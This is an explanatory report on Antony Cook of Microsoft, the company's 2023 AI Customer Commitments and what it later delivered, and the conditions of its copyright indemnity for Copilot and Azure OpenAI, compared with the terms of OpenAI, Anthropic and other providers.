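# Antony Cook on Microsoft's AI Customer Commitments and AI Regulation

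## Who is Antony Cook, and what did Microsoft promise its AI customers?

Antony Cook is a corporate vice president and deputy general counsel at Microsoft, where he leads the legal group that supports the company's commercial sales worldwide. On 8 June 2023 he announced the AI Customer Commitments, three promises to organisations that use Microsoft's AI products or build their own AI applications on its cloud. Microsoft would share what it had learned about using AI responsibly, create an AI Assurance Program to help customers meet legal and regulatory requirements, and support customers in setting up their own oversight of AI. In September 2023 Microsoft added a promise to defend commercial customers against certain copyright claims. Cook has since presented that promise and Microsoft's views on AI regulation to customers and at policy forums.

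### Cook's career

Cook was a senior associate at the law firm Freshfields Bruckhaus Deringer before he joined Microsoft in 2002, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft’s Legal Group Reshuffling Creates New In-House Roles* (2021). He worked in Istanbul and then Dubai as associate general counsel for the Middle East and Africa. He then moved to Singapore, where he led the legal and government affairs staff who supported Microsoft's sales in Asia. These postings come from the profile *Antony Cook* by the World Justice Project, an organisation that promotes the rule of law and has Cook on its board.

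Cook's current job dates from the summer of 2021, when Brad Smith (2021), Microsoft's president, told the legal department in a memo to expect "our biggest re-organization in 20 years". Nine days later Bloomberg Law reported, citing a source at the company, that Cook would move from chief legal counsel for Asia to a new job overseeing all regional legal roles. He now leads the Customer and Partner Solutions group from Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, Washington.

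Published figures for the size of that group disagree. Microsoft's *Governing AI*, a policy booklet for British readers that appeared after the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, gives more than 350 legal and government affairs professionals in more than 50 countries. European Forum Alpbach's *Anthony Cook*, a speaker biography for a 2024 conference in Austria, gives over 380 employees. The World Justice Project's undated profile, which was online in April 2026, gives only 200 "legal professionals". That figure is probably the latest, because the profile describes Cook as chair of the National Center for APEC (NCAPEC), a business association, while the Alpbach biography describes him as a member of the center's executive committee. NCAPEC interviewed him as chair for its thirtieth anniversary. The group may have shrunk, or the lower figure may leave out the government affairs staff whom the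 higher ones include.

The Alpbach biography and Delphi Economic Forum's *Antony Cook* give his title as corporate vice president and deputy general counsel. The Delphi speaker page gives no year but lists a session on Thursday 11 April, which fits 2024. The World Justice Project profile omits the title, but in April 2026 it still listed him as head of Customer and Partner Solutions. Some outlets, including the Alpbach forum, spell his first name "Anthony", but his byline on Microsoft's official blog is "Antony".

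### The announcement of June 2023

Cook made the announcement in a post on the company's blog, *Announcing Microsoft's AI Customer Commitments*. His starting point was that governments were working out how existing law applied to AI and whether they needed new law, and that the burden would not stop with them or with technology companies. Every organisation that creates or uses AI systems, he wrote in the post that Microsoft (2023) published, "will need to develop and implement its own governance systems". Governance here means the internal rules, reviews and responsibilities by which an organisation decides which uses of AI to allow and how to check them. Most of Microsoft's customers had no such thing for AI in mid-2023, and Microsoft had been building one since 2017, with what Cook put at nearly 350 engineers, lawyers and policy experts. (This is a different group of people from his own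 legal team, though the numbers happen to be close.)

The first commitment was to pass on that experience. Cook listed the documents that customers would get:

- the Responsible AI Standard, which is Microsoft's internal rulebook for building AI systems;
- the template and guide for an AI Impact Assessment, the exercise in which a product team writes down, before it builds anything, who could come to harm and what would prevent it;
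- Transparency Notes, which describe in plain language what a given AI service can do, where it fails and which uses it suits;
- primers on how Microsoft puts all this into practice.

He also promised to share key parts of the curriculum Microsoft uses to train its own employees, and to provide "dedicated resources and expertise in regions around the world" to answer customers' questions.

Microsoft's second commitment was an AI Assurance Program with four parts. First, Microsoft would help customers deal with their regulators, as it had done for some years with banks that wanted to move to the cloud. Cook tied this to what he called KY3C, a set of duties to know one's cloud, customers and content that borrows from banking's "know your customer" rules. Second, Microsoft would "attest" to how it was implementing the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to managing AI risks that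 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had recently published. Third, it would bring customers together in councils to hear what they wanted from its AI products. Fourth, it would press governments for regulation that was effective and interoperable, meaning that different countries' rules would be compatible.

The four parts of the program offer less than its name implies. In accounting and security, assurance usually means that someone examines a system and gives an opinion on it. Cook's list doesn't commit Microsoft to inspecting a customer's application, certifying it or answering for it if a regulator objects. The program would "help" customers ensure that their applications met the law, but customers remained legally responsible. The advocacy is hard to see as a service to customers, since Microsoft would presumably have lobbied for its preferred rules anyway.

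The third commitment covered customers' own AI systems. Microsoft would form a dedicated team of AI legal and regulatory experts in regions around the world. This promise overlaps heavily with the regional resources in the first commitment. Microsoft would also start a program with selected partners that already advised clients on testing and adopting AI, beginning with the accounting and consulting firms PwC and EY.

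An outsider could check some of these promises by finding out whether the documents are available, whether a responsible person or body has issued a dated attestation, whether the council has members and meetings, and whether the partner program has partners. Regulator support and advocacy are statements of intent, and it would be very difficult to show that Microsoft had failed to provide them. The promise of regional experts is only partly checkable, because only Microsoft knows which of its people count, and a group with lawyers in more than 50 countries could satisfy the wording by giving some of them a new title. The post has no deadlines, budgets or headcounts for any of the promises, and no remedy for a customer who thinks Microsoft has broken one.

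Cook described the program twice more in the following months. In an interview for the autumn 2023 issue of Technology Record, a trade magazine that described him as the program's leader, he went through all four parts, including the NIST attestation. His contribution to Microsoft's British booklet lists only three parts, leaving out the attestation. The omission does not suggest that Microsoft had dropped the promise, since the company includes broad implementation of the NIST framework among its general commitments elsewhere in the booklet and repeated the promise to attest in 2024. Perhaps an editor thought that an American agency's guidance would mean little to British customers. Implementing the framework is still different from attesting to it, because only an attestation gives a customer something to show a regulator.

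### First reactions

On the day of the announcement, Kurt Mackie wrote in Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft Floats AI Customer Commitments* (2023) that the commitments "appear to be general statements of principle" and that Microsoft had not described the exact details of the AI Assurance Program. He noted that the company had recently cut its Ethics and Society team, which had worked with its software developers on early uses of AI, but had since talked of hiring more people for responsible AI.

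Muskaan Saxena was harsher in TechRadar's *Microsoft doesn't want us to be scared of AI*. Saxena liked the plan for regional experts who could answer questions in a customer's language, and thought they would help business owners. But under the heading "Too little too late", Saxena argued that Microsoft had released the technology first and thought about its users afterwards, and that its willingness to get rid of its ethics team did not inspire confidence that it would keep these promises. Other coverage, such as Windows Central's *Microsoft outlines its 'AI Customer Commitments' to keep artificial intelligence in check*, mostly repeated Cook's wording.

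Mackie's complaint about missing detail was fair, and it applies to more than half of what Cook announced. The argument from the ethics team cut is weaker. That team advised Microsoft's own developers, whereas the commitments concern legal and practical help for business customers. A company can easily neglect ethics advice for its developers and still help its customers, because that help sells software. Saxena also wrote partly about people chatting with Bing, Microsoft's consumer search engine, and the commitments did not cover them. By Microsoft's own count, its responsible AI staff grew from 350 to more than 400 in the second half of 2023. The cut is a reason to doubt Microsoft's priorities in early 2023, but only slight evidence about whether it would publish a document or convene a council.

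Cook had already answered the charge of vagueness in the post. He wrote that the commitments "are only the start" and that Microsoft would have to build on them as technology and regulation changed. That is reasonable for an announcement, but it also means the commitments have to be judged mainly by what came afterwards.

### What Microsoft delivered

Most of the evidence comes from Microsoft. In July 2023 the company promised to report every year on its responsible AI work, and it has since published three reports: the *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024), the *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) and the *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). Microsoft decides what to include in them and what to count. The table compares what they contain on the five promises an outsider might be able to check. For 2025 and 2026, "not mentioned" means not mentioned in the parts about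 support for customers.

| Promise of June 2023 | 2024 report | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and training | 33 Transparency Notes since 2019 | 40 Transparency Notes; public guide to AI literacy | Rewritten Responsible AI Standard; free course on AI security testing |
| NIST attestation | Still a promise | Framework guides internal work; attestation not mentioned | Internal work aligned with framework; attestation not mentioned |
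| Customer councils | Microsoft "continue[s] to engage" with them | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Regional legal experts | Not in the list of commitments | "Hundreds of meetings and events" with customers | Training for over 20,000 people, customers among them |
| Partner program | 11 partners | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The documents are the clearest success, and the only case anyone can check without relying on Microsoft's word. But much of this material was available before Cook promised it. Microsoft says it publicly released the Responsible AI Standard in 2022, a year before the post, and the first Transparency Notes in 2019. For these documents, Microsoft largely promised to continue what it was already doing, although the later notes are a real addition.

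The training material is newer. By 2025 Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI had released an AI Literacy Starting Guide for vendors and customers, with material for different roles and levels of knowledge. In August 2025 Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's AI systems to find weaknesses, released a free ten-part course. It is unclear how much of this comes from the curriculum for Microsoft's own employees, which is what Cook had offered. Microsoft has also rewritten the Standard since 2022. It now has one chapter for those who develop AI, a new one for those who deploy other companies' AI, and extra requirements for particular cases such as agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy, so a customer who modelled its own rules on the 2022 text is following a version that Microsoft has replaced.

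The NIST attestation is the most specific promise in the post, and the one whose fulfilment is hardest to find. NIST's framework divides risk management into four functions. An organisation *governs* by setting policies and assigning responsibility, *maps* the risks of a given system, *measures* how often they occur and how well the safeguards work, and *manages* them by reducing or monitoring them. In May 2024, eleven months after the post, Microsoft still wrote of "our promise to attest". The closest thing to a fulfilment came earlier, when the British government asked AI companies about their safety practices before the November 2023 summit. Microsoft (2023) used NIST's terms in its reply to show how it was carrying out its commitment to implement the framework. All three annual reports also describe the company's practices under the same four headings.

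The reports give a detailed general account of how Microsoft applies the framework, and customers can learn a good deal from them. Whether they count as an attestation depends on how strictly the term is defined. A bank's compliance officer would expect a formal declaration with a defined scope to keep on file, and Microsoft does not appear to have published one. It may give such a statement to customers privately.

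By 2026 several Microsoft products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub Copilot and the development platform Microsoft Foundry, were certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Many customers would probably prefer this, and because certification involves an outside audit, it is the best independent evidence in the record. However, the standard is different from NIST's, and the certification covers Microsoft's management of its own products, so a customer who builds a hiring tool on Foundry can't use the certificate to show that the tool is lawful.

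There is very little public information about the customer councils. In 2024 Microsoft wrote that it was listening to their views, in nearly the same words as the original promise, but gave no members, dates or results. There seems to be no public record of a council leading to a product change. The councils may well have met, since large software companies routinely consult their big customers. But because that consultation is routine, promising an unspecified council adds little to what a customer could already expect.

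There are signs of activity by the regional experts, but no headcount. Microsoft reported in 2025 that, since launching the commitments, it had held hundreds of meetings and events with customers around the world on how to use its AI products and deal with the risks. It said it had also written guidance for them, including advice for lawyers on instructing a chatbot and material on the European Union's AI Act. This sounds like the work Cook described. The 2026 figure of more than 20,000 people trained is much less informative, because it includes engineers and policymakers as well as customers, and the surrounding account is mostly about security training.

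The AI Act also makes the later evidence harder to interpret. As Microsoft explained, the Act divides duties along the supply chain, so a company that supplies AI components must support a business customer that builds them into a high-risk application. Some of what Cook offered voluntarily in 2023 is therefore becoming a legal duty in Europe, and Microsoft may publish documentation today more because of the Act than because of the commitments.

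The partner program grew from two firms to 11 in its first year, a figure Microsoft could hardly have made up. There is no record of what the firms did for customers under the program or whether it differed from the consulting they already sold, and the program does not appear in later accounts. Outside evidence is also missing for the AI Assurance Program as a whole. Microsoft wrote in 2024 that it had created the program, but no customer, regulator or partner seems to have published an account of using it.

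What Microsoft counted as part of the commitments changed over the same three years. In his autumn 2023 interview with Technology Record, Cook listed the three promises and added the new copyright indemnity as a fourth. The 2024 report also included it. A year later Microsoft wrote that the AI Customer Commitments had launched in 2023 "starting with our Customer Copyright Commitment", but this is the wrong order, since Cook's post came three months before the indemnity. The 2026 report has no section on the commitments. Its pages for customers are mainly about software tools for testing and controlling AI systems. These may be more useful to a developer than a council or a consultant would be, but they were not part of the June 2023 promises.

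The change of emphasis is understandable, because a customer's lawyer can put a promise to pay a judgment in a contract but can do little with an offer of engagement and shared learning. Microsoft seems to have kept its broader promises in part, most clearly where they were least burdensome, and it has gradually stopped reporting on the rest.

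## What does Microsoft's copyright commitment cover, and on what conditions?

Microsoft announced the copyright indemnity on 7 September 2023 as the Copilot Copyright Commitment. *Microsoft announces new Copilot Copyright Commitment for customers*, signed by president Brad Smith and chief legal officer Hossein Nowbar, addressed businesses that pay for Copilots, Microsoft's AI assistants. If someone sued such a business for copyright infringement over its use of a Copilot or the output, Microsoft would defend the business and pay any adverse judgment or settlement, provided the business had used the filters built into the product.

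Cook did not sign the announcement, and his description of the indemnity in Technology Record that autumn follows Smith and Nowbar's almost word for word. In Microsoft's British booklet, an unsigned section explains the indemnity right after the pages that carry Cook's name. It is unclear whether he helped draft it.

Smith and Nowbar gave three reasons for the offer. First, Microsoft charges for its Copilots, so any legal trouble they cause should be Microsoft's problem. It had defended customers against patent claims on the same principle for roughly two decades. Second, Microsoft was "sensitive to the concerns of authors" and thought that it, rather than its customers, should address them. Third, it had built filters into the Copilots to make infringing output less likely, and an indemnity that required customers to use them would encourage everyone to respect copyright.

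The arguments about patents and filters are reasonable. The argument about authors is harder to follow, because authors get nothing from the indemnity unless they sue and then win or settle. Even then, they benefit at most from having a defendant who can afford to pay, and an author who sues a small firm may have to face Microsoft's lawyers.

### How the indemnity works

Microsoft had already agreed to defend customers against claims that its products infringed someone's intellectual property. In a licensing notice on the day of the announcement, Microsoft (2023) extended that duty, effective 1 October 2023, to the content its Copilots generate. Customers did not have to sign anything, because Microsoft made the change in its Product Terms, the standard conditions for everyone who licenses its products.

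The clause, in the *For Online Services* section of Microsoft's terms, changes two duties. Microsoft must defend the customer against intellectual property claims over the customer's use or distribution of AI output. The customer no longer has to defend Microsoft against such claims, which its licensing agreement might otherwise require. Both changes depend on the same conditions, so a customer who fails to meet one can lose Microsoft's protection and again have to defend Microsoft.

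At launch the commitment covered paid commercial Copilots, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot in Word and Excel and GitHub Copilot, along with Bing Chat Enterprise. It excluded free and consumer products and any Copilot that a customer had custom-built. By August 2026 the definition in Microsoft's *Glossary* covered any Copilot and any Azure OpenAI model in Microsoft Foundry Models, the current home of the Azure OpenAI Service. Each must be sold through volume licensing or come with a paid subscription, and free Copilot previews are excluded. A "Copilot" is any Microsoft generative AI service that the company identifies as one, so whether the indemnity applies can depend on a product's name. For Azure, Microsoft also excludes Early Access Previews, which customers may not use in live systems.

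The commitment covers other intellectual property claims as well as copyright claims. Microsoft's 2023 notice listed copyright, patents, trademarks, trade secrets and the right of publicity, which is a person's right to control commercial use of their name or likeness. It excluded defamation and other claims that do not concern intellectual property. Microsoft said it put only copyright in the name because that was where people argued most about generative AI. The June edition of *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), by the licensing consultancy SAMexpert, describes protection from copyright claims, while the August edition correctly refers to intellectual property claims.

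Trademark claims are on the list of what the commitment covers, but the contract excludes those about output "as used in commerce or the course of trade". TechTarget's *Microsoft Copilot Copyright Commitment explained* gives the example of a company that uses Copilot to make marketing materials with an original-looking logo, which turns out to resemble someone else's trademark. Microsoft would not defend that company. Most trademark disputes are about use in trade, so the commitment can't cover many of them.

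Besides the trademark exclusion, the contract sets three conditions for every product:

- The customer must not have disabled, evaded or interfered with the filters and other safety systems while producing the output.
- It must not change, use or distribute the output in a way that it knows, or should know, is likely to infringe someone's rights.
- It must have sufficient rights to its input, which includes the prompt and any documents it used to tailor the model's answers.

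The words "should know" make the second condition stricter than the announcement, in which Smith and Nowbar wrote of customers who "attempt to generate infringing materials". A marketing department that publishes an obvious picture of a famous cartoon character could lose its protection even if it never asked for the character. The contract looks more generous than the 2023 notice on edited output. Microsoft wrote in the notice that it would not cover modifications of output, but the contract excludes only those the customer should know are likely to infringe. Microsoft could still argue that a claim about a sentence the customer added is not a claim about output.

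### Applications that customers build themselves

On 15 November 2023, Microsoft extended the commitment to commercial customers of the Azure OpenAI Service and renamed it the Customer Copyright Commitment. Microsoft designs the safety systems in most Copilots, and customers can't alter them, but a company that builds its own application on an OpenAI model writes the model's standing instructions and chooses how strictly to filter its output. Under the original terms, Microsoft would have been covering software whose safeguards the customer controlled.

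It therefore also required the customer to have put in place every safeguard that Microsoft's documentation makes mandatory for the application. The table combines the requirements and dates in an earlier version of Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* with the rule for Copilot Studio that SAMexpert found in the version of 20 March 2026. A metaprompt is a standing instruction that the model receives before it sees a user's message. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model ignore its rules.

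| Type of application | What the customer must do | Effective date |
|---|---|---|
| Any application on Azure OpenAI | Include a metaprompt that directs the model to prevent copyright infringement | 1 December 2023 |
| Any application on Azure OpenAI | Test for output of other people's content, deal with any significant ongoing copying, and keep a report | 1 December 2023 |
| Open text generation, such as writing assistance or journalism | Set the filters for protected text and for jailbreaks to block | 1 December 2023 |
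| Code generation | Set the jailbreak filter to block; set the protected-code filter to block, or to label matches and then obey any licence it cites | 1 December 2023 |
| Text or code with asynchronous filtering | Accept that the indemnity excludes output the filter flags afterwards, except code whose cited licence the customer obeys | 21 May 2024 |
| Image generation, speech transcription with OpenAI's Whisper, other uses | Nothing beyond the metaprompt and the testing | None |
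| GitHub Copilot | Block suggestions that duplicate existing code, or obey the cited licences | 1 November 2023 |
| Copilot Studio | Run any external model in Azure OpenAI, with that service's mitigations | Not stated |

Most of these are settings that a developer can switch on in minutes. Testing takes more work because the customer has to design tests that would reveal copied text, act on the results and keep the report in case of a claim. Microsoft asks customers to test only what they have built, not its own services directly.

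A customer who asks Microsoft to take over a lawsuit must show that it met all the requirements. These can change, and Microsoft generally gives customers six months to adopt a new mitigation, but for a new service, feature or model the requirement can apply from the day of launch. SAMexpert points out that a customer may therefore need the version of the requirements page that was in force when the disputed output appeared. The requirements apply to any product whose instructions or safety systems a customer can configure, even if the customer keeps the default settings.

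Edits to the contract are also easy to miss. On 1 August 2026 Microsoft removed the mention of Azure OpenAI from this condition, which now applies to every covered product with configurable safeguards. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) lists this only as a minor clarification of the language on responsible use of AI. The change had little practical effect because the old wording already included other configurable products. On 15 November 2026 Microsoft logged another clarification of its responsible-use terms, concerning AI output, which may also have affected the commitment.

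### Other developers' models and AI agents

Microsoft's products now include models from several companies, and the indemnity depends on how a customer accesses them. In September 2025, for example, the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2025) warned that Microsoft's documentation excluded Anthropic's Claude models in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Studio from the commitment, because Anthropic processed the data outside Microsoft's systems. On 7 January 2026, Anthropic became a Microsoft subprocessor, meaning a supplier that handles customer data under Microsoft's contracts. Microsoft now applies the commitment to Anthropic models used inside both products. The models are off by default in the European Union, the European Free Trade Association countries and the United Kingdom, where a customer's administrator has to turn them on.

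Companies can build on models from many developers in Foundry, but Microsoft's indemnity covers only the Azure OpenAI models. Microsoft publishes extra terms for some of the others, some of which require the customer to indemnify the model's developer. A customer who switches from an OpenAI model to Meta's Llama therefore loses Microsoft's indemnity and must indemnify Meta against third-party claims over the customer's use of Llama. Black Forest Labs, which makes image models, requires a similar promise that expressly includes claims over output. Mistral offers to defend customers against claims that its products infringe copyright, patents or trademarks, unless the claim arises from the customer's data or from changes to the model or its output.

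Many companies build AI agents in Copilot Studio, which Microsoft added to the commitment in June 2025, according to SAMexpert. TechTarget's report that the product was not covered is out of date, though it matches the exclusion of custom-built Copilots at launch. In June 2026 Microsoft deleted the contract clause that named Copilot Studio, without mentioning this in its list of changes. SAMexpert concluded that coverage continues because the mitigations page still has a section on the product. This seems right, since the general definition includes "any Copilot". A customer who connects an outside model to Copilot Studio loses protection for that model's output unless the model runs in Azure OpenAI with the required mitigations. Claude is treated differently when Microsoft itself supplies it within Copilot Studio.

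An agent built directly on an OpenAI model in Foundry counts as the customer's own application and needs the mitigations in the table. The Product Terms also make customers solely responsible for ensuring that the agents they build comply with the law. The commitment concerns claims over output, but agents can also do things like download files from a website. It is much less clear that Microsoft would have to defend a customer whose agent copied something without permission while carrying out a task.

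### A worked example

Suppose a bookseller builds a chatbot on an OpenAI model in Foundry to write reading guides. One guide reproduces two pages of a recent novel. The bookseller emails it to subscribers, and the publisher sues in the United States. Under section 504 of the US Copyright Act, a publisher that registered the novel in time can ask for statutory damages instead of proving what it lost. These usually range from $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed, but can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The novel counts as one work, however many subscribers received the guide.

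In the first version of the story, the bookseller has done everything Microsoft requires. Its metaprompt told the model to avoid copyright infringement, both filters were set to block, and it had tested the chatbot for copied passages and kept the report, but the text filter missed this passage. The bookseller passes the lawsuit to Microsoft with its evidence. It must also meet the general conditions, so it can't have given the model a copy of the novel it had no right to use, or have recognised the passage before sending the guide out. Microsoft then conducts the defence and pays the $30,000 if the court awards it, or the settlement if the two sides settle. The bookseller would be wise to withdraw the guide at once, because after reading the publisher's complaint it can hardly say it had no reason to expect infringement.

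Now suppose that the bookseller did all of this except the testing. The passage is the same, and a test might well have missed it too. But Microsoft can refuse the claim, because the contract requires *all* the mitigations, even one that would have made no difference. The bookseller then has to find its own lawyers and pay the $750 to $30,000 itself, or up to $150,000 if the court finds the infringement wilful. The court may also order it to pay the publisher's legal fees. If the publisher sues Microsoft as well, the bookseller may have to defend Microsoft under its licensing agreement.

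Microsoft could still refuse coverage after the testing is done if the customer uses asynchronous filtering. In this mode, the chatbot shows its text before the filter has finished checking it, and the indemnity excludes any passage the filter flags afterward.

For a single novel, the lawyers would probably cost more than the damages, so Microsoft's promise to run the defence may be worth more to the bookseller than its promise to pay the judgment. The promise to pay matters more if the chatbot has copied from many books. Damages for 100 novels would ordinarily range from $75,000 to $3 million, and could reach $15 million if the infringement were wilful.

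## How much is the copyright commitment worth to a customer?

The commitment is worth most to a customer that is sued and can prove it met every condition. Few businesses can be sure in advance that they would be in that position, and much of the outside criticism is about this uncertainty.

### Do the conditions give Microsoft a way out?

Four days after Microsoft's announcement, *Why Microsoft's Copilot Copyright Commitment may not mean much for customers (yet)* (Foley, 2023) reported two objections from Michael Cherry, an analyst at Directions on Microsoft. Cherry first asked whether a promise in a blog post was enforceable before it was in customers' contracts. Microsoft addressed this by including the promise in its Product Terms from October 2023.

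The second objection was that the conditions might act as a "Get Out of Jail Free" card for Microsoft. Customers must not give a Copilot material they have no right to use, and Cherry said people often don't understand when they lack that right. The hardest cases involve exceptions such as fair use, the US doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original, so even specialists disagree about the result.

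The wording of the contract supports Cherry on input but much less on output. Microsoft applies a "should know" test to output, so an employee who unknowingly publishes a paragraph from an obscure novel can stay covered. The input condition has no such test, so an honest mistake about rights would not keep the employee covered.

Suppose an analyst pastes a paid newsletter into Copilot and sends the summary to clients, believing this is fair use, and the newsletter's publisher sues. If the court rejects the fair use defence, the analyst's employer probably never had sufficient rights to the input, and Microsoft can refuse to pay. If the court accepts it, there are no damages to pay. Microsoft's promise to pay damages is therefore worth very little in a dispute like this. Its promise to defend the customer could still help, provided Microsoft takes on the case before the court rules on fair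 use.

Microsoft's answer to this kind of criticism is Smith and Nowbar's argument that the conditions encourage everyone to respect copyright. This is convincing for filters, which a customer can leave on, but less convincing where the customer can't tell that anything is wrong. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025), a theoretical paper on copyright and generative models, argues that punishing users cannot make them avoid copying they can't control.

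The same paper accepts that restrictions on input and on edited output are sensible, but warns that applying them could require a complex forensic reconstruction of how someone produced the disputed text. Lawyers might have to examine the prompts, any extra training data and any other software involved. The paper proposes a simpler rule: the model's provider pays if the copied work appeared too often in the training data. Experts for each side could check this, and customers would not have to prove anything about their own conduct. The rule would appeal to customers, but it depends on a special training method and on data in which no protected material appears more than once, even in adapted form. The paper calls it "hopeless" to build a dataset like this that is large enough to pre-train a foundation model, but says that one with tens of thousands of items, enough to adapt an existing model,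 might be feasible.

Law firms have mostly advised caution. According to Ropes & Gray's *In Law360 Attorneys Urge Businesses to Navigate Generative AI Indemnity Shields* (2024), these promises tend to have gray areas and gaps that may leave businesses exposed. In *Caveat creator*, an article for the financial industry, intellectual property lawyers likewise told users to check the fine print. Segal McCambridge's *Microsoft Corporation Leads the Artificial Intelligence Industry in Bearing Liability* is more favourable, as its title suggests. Microsoft did announce its indemnity two months before OpenAI, but that is little evidence of how good the terms are.

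Farrer & Co's *Exploring AI indemnities* asks whether providers make these offers out of benevolence or self-interest, and says one main reason is to make users more confident about the tools. Self-interest doesn't make the contract less binding, but there is a danger that customers will feel more confident than the contract justifies. Cherry thought the announcement would satisfy most customers, and that some would assume they were indemnified and could use Copilot as much as they wanted.

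### Losses that the commitment leaves with the customer

Even if Microsoft pays for the defence and the damages, a court can issue an injunction ordering the customer to stop distributing the disputed material. A publisher might have to pulp a print run, or a software company might have to withdraw a release. Microsoft has not promised to compensate the customer for lost sales, and it can't repair the customer's reputation.

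The customer could also lose the AI product itself. Law Insider, a database of contracts, reproduces a standard Microsoft clause on claims that a product infringes someone's rights. If Microsoft can't resolve the claim, it may replace the product with an equivalent, or end the customer's licence and refund prepaid fees. Microsoft doesn't cover customers who keep using the product after it has told them to stop. Losing the product would be a nuisance for an office that uses Copilot to draft emails, but a company that had spent a year building a service on one model would lose most of that work and get back only its prepaid fees.

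Microsoft's existing duty of defence covers only products that the customer has not modified or combined with anything else. The copyright commitment extends that duty to output, but it is unclear how far this limit applies there. Applying it strictly would make little sense for Azure OpenAI, which customers buy to build into their own software.

Some losses involve no lawsuit. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes how Valve, which runs a large online store for computer games, rejected a game because it was unclear who legally owned its AI-generated art. An indemnity against legal claims would not compensate the developer for that rejection. Valve relaxed its policy in January 2024, but any publisher or distributor could adopt one like the original.

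People who use consumer products are worse off still. In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, law professors Newman and Sawicki (2026) examined the online terms of 86 widely available tools. The terms of only two, Adobe Firefly and SummarizeBot, included a promise to indemnify users in some circumstances if output infringed someone's copyright. The terms of 75 required the user to indemnify the provider, and for 60 of these tools, merely using the service could trigger that duty. In the professors' example, a jury awards $300,000 against a provider for ten infringing outputs, and the provider could then demand the whole sum from the user.

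Newman and Sawicki concede that a company has good business reasons not to bankrupt its paying customers. But they point out that the music industry sued people who shared songs online, one of whom faced a $1.92 million verdict over 24 songs, and that if a provider went bankrupt, its trustee might have a duty to collect from former users. Neither danger applies directly to customers who meet Microsoft's conditions. But when an employee uses a free chatbot on a personal account, that chatbot's consumer terms apply, even if the employer pays for Copilot. The risk of bankruptcy is also a reason to prefer Microsoft's indemnity to a start-up's, because Microsoft is much more likely to be able to pay.

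### How rival indemnities compare

OpenAI and Anthropic make similar promises to business customers. The table compares Microsoft's commitment with OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*.

| Issue | Microsoft | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited output | Covered, unless the customer should know the edit is likely to infringe | Not covered | Not covered to the extent the claim arises from the edit |
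| Output combined with other companies' products | No separate exclusion for output | Not covered | Not covered to the extent the claim arises from the combination |
| Output the customer should know infringes | Not covered | Not covered, even if only the customer's end users should have known | Not covered |
| Customer's input | Customer needs sufficient rights | Customer and its end users need the right to use it | Claims arising from input not covered |
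| Safety features | Customer must not disable or evade them; configurable products also need the required mitigations | Customer must not disable, ignore or fail to use them | No separate condition |
| Trademark claims over use in trade | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Microsoft's terms are the most generous on editing, which matters because businesses rarely publish AI output without editing it. Read literally, OpenAI's exclusion for edited output would apply to a copywriter who rewrote one sentence. OpenAI also excludes beta services and Prompt-to-Voice, a feature that creates synthetic voices. Its output indemnity for ChatGPT covers the Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare plans but appears to leave out ChatGPT Business.

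Anthropic's indemnity expressly includes claims over the data it used to train its models. The indemnity is not subject to Anthropic's general liability limit, which is the fees a customer paid in the previous 12 months. Most of the exclusions apply only "to the extent" that a claim arises from an excluded cause, so a customer who rewrote one passage might keep its protection for another. Microsoft, by contrast, requires customers to meet all its conditions. Anthropic chooses the lawyers and the strategy, but a customer can reasonably refuse a settlement that would make it admit wrongdoing.

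Microsoft asks the most of customers who build their own applications. They must test for copied text and keep a report, which neither rival's indemnity clause requires. A company that wants to build on an OpenAI model can buy it through Microsoft, do the testing and keep its protection when it edits the output. Or it can buy from OpenAI with less paperwork and accept that edited output isn't covered.

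Other large providers make similar offers. *Dream machine* (2026), a report on AI and the creative economy, lists indemnities from Google for output from its Vertex AI and Workspace products, from Adobe for enterprise customers of its image generator Firefly, and from IBM, uncapped, for content made with watsonx. Amazon also indemnifies customers for the output of some of its AI services.

An indemnity shows that a company expects to be able to afford the claims it covers. It may expect this because it licensed its data, because its filters work, or because it thinks few people will sue its customers. An indemnity is therefore weaker evidence of consent than *Dream machine* suggests when it calls one a "receipt" and the clearest single signal that a company obtained proper consent for its training material. Anthropic, for example, promises to defend its customers, yet it paid $1.5 billion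 to settle claims that it had used pirated books.

### What the lawsuits over training mean for customers

Most prominent copyright suits are against AI developers for copying works to train their models. For example, the programmers who brought a class action over GitHub Copilot in 2022 sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI rather than the businesses that used the tool. Microsoft's commitment concerns what customers do with output, so these cases affect customers only indirectly.

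In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled that AI developers had made fair use of books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, but wrote that copying books for training would often be illegal and that the authors who sued had made the wrong arguments.

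Neither judge had to decide whether a user infringes copyright by publishing what a model produces. Alsup pointed out that the authors suing Anthropic had not claimed its chatbot gave users infringing copies, and that such a claim would have made it a different case. In the Meta case, even prompts designed to extract text produced no more than 50 words from any of the authors' books. So even if developers won completely on training, that would not excuse the bookseller in the earlier example, who emailed subscribers two pages of a novel.

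On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit appeals court ruled that ROSS Intelligence's use of case summaries from the legal database Westlaw to train a rival search tool was not fair use. Neal & Leroy's *Reflecting on Key AI Developments of 2025* had predicted that the decision would indicate how courts would treat training on proprietary data. But The Rio Times reported that the court distinguished the tool from generative AI, so whether training generative AI on such data is fair use remains open.

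The decision may matter more to some of Microsoft's customers than to Microsoft. A company that adapts a model using a competitor's database is in much the same position as ROSS. The condition on input covers such data, so the company would probably have to pay for its own defence.

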